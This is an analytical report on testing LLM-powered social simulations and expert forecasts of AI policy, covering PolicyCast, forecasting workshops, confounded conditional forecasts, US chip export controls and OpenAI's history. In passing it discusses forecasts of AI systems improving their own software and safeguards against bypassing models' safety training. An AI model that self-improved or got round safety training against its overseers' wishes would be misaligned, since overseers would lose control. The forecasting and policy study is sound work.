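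One way to test a simulation is to build it without data on certain real policy changes, then have it predict their effects. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, tried something close to this for the United Arab Emirates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each day, ten simulated residents received a score for how strict the rules were and gave the probability that they would go to work, shop or stay at home. The researchers scaled these answers to fit a year of data on people's movements, then tested the simulation on later dates.

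The simulation's average error was 20.7% lower than that of a standard statistical model, but the gain came entirely from one of six categories, visits to workplaces, where the simulation's error was 8 points and the statistical model's was 70. Across the other five categories, the simulation's average error was 18% higher. The test used only ten dates, and the language model's training data probably included information about the pandemic. When Koaik and colleagues simulated looser rules for a day in April 2020, the simulated share of people staying at home fell from 93% to 73%. The direction is believable, but there is no record of what looser rules would have done that day to check the result against.

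Natural experiments would test such differences more directly. In a natural experiment, circumstances divide similar people or organisations into groups almost at random. If a country requires incident reports only from companies with more than 250 employees, companies with 240 and 260 are probably much alike, so researchers can estimate the rule's effect from any jump in reporting at the threshold. Modellers could give a simulation only what people knew before the rule, have it predict the jump, and register the prediction before anyone analysed the data. A few dozen such tests would show whether simulations predict direct effects better than experts do, but not much about how well they predict catastrophes 20 years later.

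The third test is to simulate an experiment with parallel worlds, such as Music Lab, and see whether the simulated worlds differ from each other as much as the human ones did. This would check the spread of outcomes as well as the average, which is possible for hardly any real policy. Hashemi and colleagues came close to such a test when they ran a version of Music Lab with AI agents. If a simulation can't reproduce how much luck affects a song's popularity, it is unlikely to estimate the odds of a treaty's possible outcomes correctly.

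### Separating society's sensitivity from the software's

Simulated histories can diverge because of how the software works, so their divergence does not show that society is chaotic. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, changed their behaviour because their character descriptions were formatted as a bullet list. A real negotiator's character does not depend on how someone formats a description of it.

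Ye and colleagues propose an audit to separate results that depend on real features of society from those that depend on how the simulation was built. Researchers first state the claim they want to make, then list the changes that would matter in reality and those that wouldn't. In a study of echo chambers, how strongly people prefer friends who agree with them is a real feature of society. If the result depends on it, the claim holds only for societies with that feature. If the result depends on the format of the personas, researchers should present it as a finding about their program rather than about people.

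The same idea can be put in numbers by building several equally reasonable versions of a simulation and running each many times:

total variance = average variance within a version + variance between the versions' averages.

If the yearly number of incidents has a standard deviation of 10 between runs of the same version, and the versions' averages have a standard deviation of 8, the total variance is 100 + 64 = 164, and the choice of version accounts for 39% of it. Extra runs can't remove that part, because they only make the estimate of each version's average more precise.

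Some of the variance within a version also comes from the language model rather than from society. Language models generate words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random they are. Raising it can make histories diverge more even though the simulated society hasn't changed. In Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, how chaotic the society appeared also depended on which model the researchers used. Only a comparison with real people can show how much chaos is realistic.

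An unstable simulation can still give a stable estimate of a policy's effect. One version might predict 40 incidents without a law and 35 with it, while another predicts 60 and 55, but in both the law prevents five incidents. Ye and colleagues measured how format changes the level of cooperation, not how it changes a policy's effect on cooperation, so their results don't rule out a stable effect. However, the level often limits the effect. A policy can raise cooperation by at most two percentage points if it starts at 98%, but by up to 77 if it starts at 23%.

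In their earlier paper, Ye and colleagues demand the strictest audits for claims about policy, because readers may mistake a simulated effect for a reliable prediction. Luo and colleagues add that even a provisional result can gain authority once it enters the official record, and that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation. Independence is especially hard to arrange for AI laws, because the best simulations would probably run on language models built by the companies the laws are meant to regulate.

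Some uses need much less validation. If simulated companies avoid the licensing law by splitting one training run between two subsidiaries, the drafters can check the law's text and close the loophole if it is real. It doesn't matter whether this happened in 3% of runs or 30%, or whether the agents would have missed the loophole if their personas had been written as a list.

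## Forecasts about AI policies

Researchers have measured few effects of AI laws, but they have collected many forecasts about the laws. They have used language models to predict which bills will pass and whom they will help, and have asked experts to estimate how likely a disaster is with and without a policy.

### Which bills pass, and whom they help

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui et al., 2026) introduces PolicyCast, a test built from 1,260 AI policies and 711 analyses by law firms, think tanks, news outlets and others. Language models receive information about a policy and predict whether it will pass, which kinds of organisation it will affect, and whether it will benefit or harm each.

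Le and colleagues tested predictions of whether 99 bills would pass, of which 38 did. They scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills predicted correctly, so random guessing scores about 0.5. A rule based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86. A language model scored 0.80 when given a summary of the bill, and 0.89 when also given a list of events leading up to it.

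The simple rule works because Congress passes hardly any AI bills. Of the 558 bills since 2015 that Le and colleagues found, 14 became law. Human forecasters also take account of this. In both June and December 2025, the crowd on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 1% chance that a federal law regulating AI would pass before the end of the year. But the rule gives the same answer for every bill, so it doesn't help predict which ones will pass.

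It is unclear how much the list of events helped. The gap between 0.86 and 0.89 amounts to two to four bills. When Le and colleagues checked events for 50 policies, they found that 229 of the events they kept came from analyses published after the date of the bill. An analyst who knows that a bill passed may pick out the events that led to it, which would give the model a hint about the outcome.

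On the other two tasks, a small model trained for them beat much larger ones. Le and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on examples from before 2024 and tested it on later policies. In predicting which of 12 broad groups a policy would affect, it had an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.43 for the best of the larger models, which were given only instructions and examples. In predicting benefit or harm, it scored 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the best larger model. Always giving the more common answer would score 0.38.

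Some of this lead may come from learning the labellers' habits, since the training and test answers came from similar sources. Training raised the score for benefit or harm only from 0.61 to 0.69 on a separate set of named organisations, where a person had researched each case.

Simulated societies usually have a separate agent for each company, ministry or lobby group. In PolicyCast, three language models forecast the effects of policies on 34 kinds of organisation, either assessing all of them at once as a neutral analyst or playing the role of one at a time. Playing the separate roles made the forecasts worse.

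| Model | Benefit or harm, one analyst | Benefit or harm, separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.71 | 0.64 |

These scores changed by at most 0.02 when the agents could read each other's answers and revise their own. In a smaller test on 20 policies, exchanging messages for 20 rounds lowered Qwen's score by 0.09. Le and colleagues think the single analyst does better because it can compare all the organisations at once.

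The agents' negotiations were also a poor guide to real ones. Agents took up an action 5.8% of the time when nobody mentioned it, 35.5% of the time after another agent argued for it, and 40.5% of the time when the instructions simply listed it as an option, so the arguments themselves apparently added nothing. In a simulation of American chip export controls, none of 77 coalitions linked American and Chinese agents. When the instructions asked agents to include a partner from the other side, 37 of 72 coalitions did.

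The main models were old by 2026. This version of GPT-3.5 dates from June 2023, and the other two models date from 2024. The best systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters. Newer models may be better at playing roles, but their training data would also include the outcomes of more of these policies.

A more basic limitation is that nobody measured the benefits and harms. For the 34 kinds of organisation, another language model extracted them from the published analyses, so the test measures how well a model predicts what analysts will write about a law. If analysts assume that licensing hurts small developers, a model that assumes the same will score well even if they are wrong. Two people separately judged 90 of the researched cases and gave the same answer in 72% of them. They agreed on 39 of the 41 cases where both saw a clear benefit or harm, so most of their disagreements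 were about whether there was a clear effect.

### A workshop's forecasts, three years on

Experts can also estimate how much a policy would change the chance of a disaster. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, held a two-day workshop with about 20 forecasters and subject experts. Will Aldred's report for Metaculus gives their median forecasts, each based on only five or six people's answers on average.

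The participants were most hopeful about two measures. One would limit how AI systems can use an API, the interface through which one program calls another, so that a language model could not call itself to improve its own software. The other, which they called a model export control, would make it illegal for Americans to openly release models above a certain power. They put the chance of such self-improvement at 90% with no API limits, 67% with API limits, and 60% with both measures.

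These figures suggest that API limits alone would do little. Participants gave API limits a 7% chance of becoming policy by 2027, and both measures together a 5% chance. So in five of every seven cases with API limits, the release ban is also in place, and the chance of self-improvement in those cases is 60%. For the average over all seven to be 67%, the chance in the other two must be about 85%, close to the 90% without any limits. With so few respondents, this could be an artifact of using medians, but it shows that a forecast "given API limits" includes the effects of whatever tends to come with them.

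Four of the workshop's other forecasts can now be scored.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The US requires reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Probably yes |
| An open-source model equals GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes, in 2024 |
| Both main candidates discuss AI meaningfully in the 2024 US presidential debate | 40% | No |
| The US president publicly opposes AI racing by 2025 | 8.5% | No |

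The first outcome depends on the exact wording of the question. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report training runs above a certain size, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The average Brier score for the four forecasts is 0.30 if the order counts, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time, and 0.12 if it doesn't. Four questions are far too few to judge the forecasters, but the order is a reason not to be confidently pessimistic about policy, because it came within about half a year of the workshop and without an AI disaster to prompt it.

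The participants also gave a 50% chance that three of the largest AI companies would jointly commit before 2027, now only weeks away, to constrain the development or deployment of AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses newer commitments by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. It is a matter of judgement whether any of these commitments is the kind of joint statement the participants meant.

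The participants gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would have a treaty on transparency about large training runs by 2030, and that forecast is still open. Forecasts about what policies would achieve are much harder to score. For API limits, the two figures are 67% and 90%, and events can test only one of them.

### Extinction and epidemics

Other researchers have used conditional forecasts to find out which events would change people's minds about AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely AI would be to cause human extinction by 2100 if the event happened and if it didn't.

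McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects to update on learning the answer. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 2% chance. If an event with a 10% chance happened, the forecast would rise to 11%, and if it didn't, the forecast would fall to 1%. On average, the answer moves the forecast by 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.8 percentage points. If the event had only a 1% chance and would still raise the forecast to 11%, the average movement would be about 0.2 points, so a question about a shocking but very unlikely event has little value.

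Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The most informative, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34% of the maximum. A question about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13%, so the superforecasters evidently thought they would learn almost nothing about extinction from such restrictions. These rankings are tentative because they come from only eight forecasters, all relatively sceptical about the danger.

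The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* is a larger study of a nearer danger. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, but rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies guarded against attempts to bypass their models' safety training and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

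The experts therefore expected the safeguards to remove about nine tenths of the added risk. This estimate can help an official choose where to spend effort, but no one will be able to check it against events soon, because a yearly risk of 1.25% means one such epidemic every 80 years on average, and 0.4% means one every 250 years.

Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The median expert had forecast a yearly risk of 1.5% if AI reached this level, so the 0.3% baseline relied on a view of AI that was out of date within months.

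Forecasters can get feedback sooner by predicting an intermediate step towards a disaster. Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models makes people better at laboratory work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, superforecasters predicted its results more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak, and their estimates moved closer together. They also thought that if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, the chance of an outbreak would be twice as high. The trial measured how AI affects laboratory work, which forecasters previously had to guess, but it can't test how that effect changes the chance of an outbreak.

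### How a good treaty can look dangerous

Subtracting one conditional forecast from another can give the wrong estimate of a policy's effect, and even the wrong sign. Suppose governments are much more likely to sign a safety treaty if they see warning signs that AI is becoming dangerous, such as a serious accident. The forecast risk of catastrophe could then be higher if the treaty is signed than if it isn't, even if the treaty reduces that risk, because governments would mostly sign when AI is more dangerous.

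| | Warning signs | No warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Chance of a treaty | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Risk of catastrophe with a treaty | 12% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a treaty | 20% | 4% |

The treaty lowers the risk in both columns. But a treaty follows warning signs with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and comes without them with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so

risk given a treaty = (0.18 × 12% + 0.07 × 2%) / 0.25 = 9.2%,

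risk given no treaty = (0.12 × 20% + 0.63 × 4%) / 0.75 = 6.6%.

A perfectly informed forecaster would correctly report that catastrophe is more likely if governments sign the treaty, because the treaty is partly a sign of danger. Warning signs appear in 72% of the histories with a treaty and 16% of those without one.

To find the treaty's effect, we have to keep the chance of warning signs the same and change only whether governments sign. If they always signed, the average risk would be 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 2%, or 5.0%. If they never signed, it would be 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 4%, or 8.8%. The treaty therefore lowers the risk by 3.8 points, although the conditional forecasts make it appear to raise the risk by 2.6 points.

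Participants in the 2023 workshop gave American limits on computing power a 30% chance by 2025 if a moderate AI disaster came first, and 10% otherwise. If disasters also make self-improving AI more likely, or are a sign of it, the gap between 90% and 67% understates the effect of API limits. But governments that pass strict rules may also be careful in other ways, in which case the gap overstates the effect.

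The two influences can also cancel out. If only a third of warnings led to a treaty in the example, the risk would be about 7.9% both with and without one. Learning that governments had signed a treaty would then not change a forecaster's estimate of the risk, although the treaty would still lower the risk from 8.8% to 5.0%. So the superforecasters in the study by McCaslin and colleagues may have thought computing restrictions useful despite their low score.

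Readers can make the same mistake with forecasts about the pace of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is rapid, and 0.08% if it is slow. A law that slowed AI down wouldn't necessarily cut the risk twelvefold, because progress might be slow for a reason the law wouldn't reproduce, such as current methods no longer working.

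### Getting from conditional forecasts to effects

If the forecasters know what causes both the policy and the danger, they can include it in the question. In the example, they would forecast the risk for each of the four combinations of treaty and warning signs, and someone would then average over the signs:

effect = 0.3 × (12% − 20%) + 0.7 × (2% − 4%) = −3.8 points.

The blogger dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, doubts that controlling for other variables works well in practice. Forecasters have to control for everything that influences both the policy and the outcome, without controlling for anything that the policy itself changes. For example, holding the size of the largest training run constant would remove much of the estimated effect of a treaty that limits training runs.

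Deciding at random whether to adopt a policy breaks the link between the danger and the policy. A government could promise to decide by coin toss one time in 20, and count only the forecasts for those decisions. As dynomight points out, it could then use the forecasts to make all its other decisions. This is close to running a trial when the rules are small, but few leaders would accept even a small chance of acting against their own judgement on a treaty about catastrophic risk.

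The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using betting markets to choose policies, suggests a milder version in *Decision Selection Bias*. Officials would randomly reject about 5% of the proposals they would otherwise adopt, which would do less harm than adopting proposals they think are bad. A reader of his post asked whether the forecasts would then have to be specifically about the random rejections. In the treaty example, they would. Random rejections are a tiny share of all cases without a treaty, so including them raises the risk given no treaty only from 6.6% to 6.7%. The risk given a random rejection is 15.5%, compared with 9.2% given a treaty. The difference of 6.3 points is the treaty's benefit in the situations where governments would want to sign it.

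Hanson thinks the problem is rarer than his critics suggest, because it arises only when the decision depends on information that the forecasters didn't have. His *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* describes an experiment by Bolton Bailey that shows how this happens. People bet on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and had a 59% chance of being always heads. A day before the betting closed, everyone would learn which kind B was. The organiser would then flip the coin with the higher price and refund the bets on the other. Coin A was the better choice on the initial information, but people bid B's price far above A's because they knew that if B turned out to be always tails, it wouldn't be flipped and they would get their money back.

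Hanson accepts that those early prices were misleading. He proposes announcing when the decision will be made, collecting forecasts just before then, and letting the officials who will decide take part, so that no new information arrives between the forecast and the decision. A forecaster asked about the treaty after the warning signs have appeared would compare 12% with 20% and get the direction of its effect right. If the decision date is uncertain, Hanson would treat each possible date as a separate decision, with waiting as one of the options.

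This seems workable for a vote in a legislature. It is harder for a treaty, where negotiations can last for years and leaders may know things about the danger that they can't reveal. Warning signs are also what makes governments act on AI, so Hanson's rare problem may be common in AI policy.

Organisers could score forecasters only on policies decided by very close votes, which are natural experiments because they could easily have gone the other way. But a narrow win can have effects of its own, such as encouraging opponents to ignore the law.

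*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts' forecasts against a proxy for each option's consequences that can be observed whichever option the government picks. For instance, experts could forecast how an independent panel will later rate two drafts of a law, and officials would be free to choose the draft with the better forecast. The forecasts would then be useful only to the extent that the panel judges the drafts well.

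The easiest improvement is to word the question better. A survey can ask how much signing a treaty would change the risk of catastrophe, given the same governments facing the same dangers, rather than how likely a catastrophe is "if governments sign the treaty". The answers would be no easier to check, but they would be estimates of the treaty's effect.

### What a six-week delay is worth

A model of AI progress can also avoid the trap, because the modeller can change one thing and leave the rest alone. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, did this for Anthropic's decision to delay its next model. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that the company postponed the model's main training by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to gain time to improve security.

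*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the project's model estimate that the 42-day delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because research continues during the delay, so the company can start in January with better methods than it had in November.

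The project expects larger effects from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop better ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. The project's model predicts that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. The delays add up because a waiting period slows every new generation of models.

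These forecasts do predict effects, but nobody will be able to check the estimated shift of two to three days. Forecasters disagree by years about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, and even if they agreed to within a month, a shift of a few days would be undetectable. The estimate is only as good as the model's assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development.

The forecast also measures time rather than safety. If better security stops someone from stealing the model, a six-week delay could be worth far more than three days of extra time. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competitors tend to copy Anthropic's safety practices, partly because they compete for the same staff. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have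 weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to copy. But a less careful rival could use the six weeks to catch up, and then the delay might do more harm than good.

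## AI governance actions whose results can be examined

Two attempts to steer AI are old enough that we can compare their results with what people predicted at the time. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and a group of entrepreneurs and researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly to keep Google from controlling the most powerful AI. Both cases are unusually large, famous and disputed. They can illustrate how an intervention's results come to differ from the plan, but we can't estimate how often interventions succeed from two hand-picked cases.

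### What people expected of the chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, announced the rules on 7 October 2022. Sellers needed a licence to send China any chip above a performance threshold, and BIS would normally refuse it. The rules also covered software for designing such chips, machines for making them and parts for the machines. Three weeks earlier, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), President Biden's national security adviser had said that the United States had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now wanted as large a lead as possible.

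Critics had already objected to a partial version of the ban, arguing that Chinese chip designers had too few customers to compete with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and that a ban would give them Nvidia's customers. In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS agreed that a ban on chips alone would have this effect, but expected the limits on software and machines to stop Chinese companies from catching up. Because BIS meant to keep the threshold fixed while chips elsewhere improved, he expected China to fall further behind every year. He also warned that Chinese factories were already hoarding equipment, that BIS was short of money and staff, and that Chinese cloud companies could buy a tenth more chips than they needed for data centres abroad and smuggle the surplus home.

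Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, took questions that month in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). He expected allies to join the controls soon and China to try to get around them. He wouldn't discount Chinese ingenuity, but thought the controls had slowed China down enough. A few months later, CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) argued that countries can't easily use their place in a supply chain as a weapon.

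People worried about AI catastrophe disagreed about whether the US export restrictions would help or hurt. In *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, the forum writer poppinfresh (2022) was unsure whether the rules would slow Chinese AI by years or decades, and whether they made war more likely. One reader guessed that they would slow China by a few years but reduce American influence over Chinese AI safety. Another thought they would signal to China that it was in an arms race and push it to invest more. Hardly any of these predictions included a probability or a quantity, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

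### How much computing power China got

Estevez was right about the allies, since Japan and the Netherlands agreed within months to restrict exports of their own chipmaking machines. The chip threshold was much less effective. A chip needed a licence only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its best chips and kept selling them to China as the A800 and H800.

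ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* measures the result in H100-equivalents, where one equals the computing power of an Nvidia H100. In the two years before the controls, China bought about 62,000 H100-equivalents in A100s, then Nvidia's best chip. In the year before BIS closed the gap in October 2023, it legally bought about 155,000 in A800s and H800s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 on roughly 2,000 H800s, then built on it to make R1, the model that brought the company worldwide attention in January 2025.

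ChinaTalk also estimated all the AI computing power available to China by early 2026.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented chips in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
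| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague independently reached nearly the same total by working backwards from what Chinese models need. But ChinaTalk raised its estimate of the chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of a single news story about smuggling by executives of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of the AI computing power in China would have been smuggled.

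Even so, China remained far behind. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. It projects that Huawei, China's largest AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026.

The gap between American and Chinese models shrank anyway. According to *US vs China*, a website that draws on Stanford University's AI Index, the best American models led the best Chinese ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in early 2023, depending on the test, and by 2.7 points in the Index's 2026 edition. The later figure seems to come from a leaderboard where users vote for the better answer, so the two may not be comparable. Still, Allen's prediction about hardware was much more accurate than any expectation that a lead in hardware would produce an equal lead in models.

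### What the controls themselves changed

The controls clearly reduced the computing power that Chinese companies got for their money. After October 2023, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, and Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on it. Epoch AI counts those chips as equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. Several of the smuggling cases it lists imply a price of $25,000 per H100, so the same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s if Nvidia could have supplied them.

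The true loss was smaller, because this unit understates how well H20s run finished models and because Chinese companies made up for part of the loss with smuggled chips. But smuggled chips could cost up to about twice the manufacturer's price, so the ban still made chips much more expensive for companies that evaded it.

People who accept the same figures still disagree about the controls' effects beyond this direct result. China's share of the world's AI computing power fell, but American companies greatly increased their spending after the release of ChatGPT, and would presumably have done so without the controls. Nobody knows how much Chinese companies would have spent if they could have bought the best chips.

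Critics can point out that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports. The think tank IFP replies that Huawei is short of chipmaking machines rather than customers, and that the Chinese government would have created demand for Chinese chips anyway. Events after America loosened the rules fit both accounts. In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences for the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, and by May it had approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, a US official told Congress that hardly any H200s had reached China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, the Chinese government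 was admitting them case by case, and buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

The Chinese government may always have meant to favour Chinese chips, or it may have adopted that policy because the controls convinced it not to depend on American ones. Either way, removing the controls after three years did not restore the earlier market.

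The narrowing gap between models is just as ambiguous. It might mean that the controls failed, or that Chinese models would be ahead without them. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests the controls held it back. But a shortage of chips can also push engineers to find methods that need less computing power, and those methods spread once a company publishes them.

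### Which surprises were avoidable

Some of the surprises could have been predicted from facts available in October 2022. Allen's article explained that a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits, so an engineer could have worked out that getting under one limit was enough to avoid the requirement. The rules also covered selling chips but not renting them. BIS closed this gap only on 16 November 2026, when it required overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their users, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports. By then, renting may have been China's largest source of computing power.

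Smuggling also had a precedent. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, which kept getting them through shell companies.

Other developments were reactions that people had foreseen, though they predicted the direction much better than the size. Estevez expected evasion, Allen described the route through foreign data centres, and the critics predicted that Chinese chipmakers would gain customers. According to Epoch AI, analysts at CNAS thought in late 2023 that smuggling was still fairly small but would grow. They were right, and CNAS (2025) later estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

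Even the officials and companies closest to the trade disagreed about what was happening. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion, but the head of BIS contradicted him, according to Quartz. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

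The political reversals were much harder to predict. In 2022, Estevez said he expected the threshold to stay where it was even as chips improved. BIS tightened it a year later. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) then allowed exports of stronger chips, up to half the number sold for use in the United States. In November 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter and had stopped shipping them.

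An analyst in 2022 could have assigned a decent probability to another party winning the next election, and perhaps to some president trading chips for other concessions, but nobody could have predicted this sequence from the text of the rule. The reversals also make it unclear what counts as the intervention. Nobody can score a forecast of what the 2022 rule would do if BIS enforced it unchanged for ten years, because BIS didn't enforce it that way.

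The release of ChatGPT may have mattered more than any of these groups, though it belongs to none of them. Allen noted in October 2022 that the banned chips made up a relatively small part of the market. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later, and the chips became some of the most sought-after products in the world. This greatly raised the stakes of the controls and the rewards for evading them. The release was the kind of change Popper meant when he argued that the growth of knowledge makes history unpredictable, although a few people inside OpenAI knew what was coming.

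### OpenAI as a counterweight

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then the leading AI company. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI regardless, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. That December they announced OpenAI, a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Backers pledged $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Musk said in an interview that the best defence against misuse of AI was for as many people as possible to have it.

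The blogger Scott Alexander objected within a week of OpenAI's launch that open research would help careless and malicious developers as well as careful ones. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accepted part of this objection in a private email to the other founders a few weeks later. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building powerful AI, and Musk agreed. The public learned of this exchange only in 2024, during a legal dispute between Musk and OpenAI. Outsiders who were surprised when OpenAI stopped publishing its best models had not known that Sutskever and Musk had favored becoming less open since the company's first weeks.

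OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft, because training large models cost far more than the founders had planned. It sold access to GPT-3 in 2020 without releasing the model, and in 2023 it declined to reveal even the size of GPT-4. Former employees founded a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021, and Musk founded another, xAI, in 2023.

Whether this made AI less concentrated depends on the measure. Several companies now build leading models, as the founders wanted. But Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from the cloud providers Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

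### Whether OpenAI sped up the race

The main evidence that it did is ChatGPT. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026), Josh You of Epoch AI credits it with starting the AI boom. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023 as investors poured money into data centres. Google, which had built a similar chatbot but not released it widely, rushed out a competitor. On this view, Altman's argument that AI was coming anyway helped speed it up, much as Ngo says Aschenbrenner's memo did.

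Google researchers had published the transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT, in 2017, and some company would eventually have used it to build a popular chatbot. If a competitor would have done so in 2023, ChatGPT started the rush only a few months early. The founding of OpenAI may still have brought the rush forward by years, if OpenAI's success with ever larger models was what persuaded others to pay for them.

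OpenAI also did important safety work. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, which companies still use to make models less harmful. But the method also made chatbots much more useful, so it helped to create ChatGPT, which set off the boom. Before ChatGPT, a reader of poppinfresh's post preferred American companies to win because OpenAI and DeepMind were openly concerned about extinction and had invested seriously in safety. In 2024, however, OpenAI dissolved a team it had formed less than a year earlier to work out how to control superhuman AI.

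OpenAI's record on openness is also mixed. It published much of its early research, kept its leading models closed from 2020, and released some open models again in 2025. By then Meta and several Chinese companies had done more to make capable models freely available.

Existing evidence could settle some of this. Google's internal plans from before November 2022 would show whether and when it intended to release its chatbot, and its budgets would show whether spending on large models was rising before OpenAI had proved their value. The job offers that OpenAI's first researchers turned down would show whether they would otherwise have done the same work at Google. Historians could also ask whether DeepMind was about to develop the 2017 safety method on its own.

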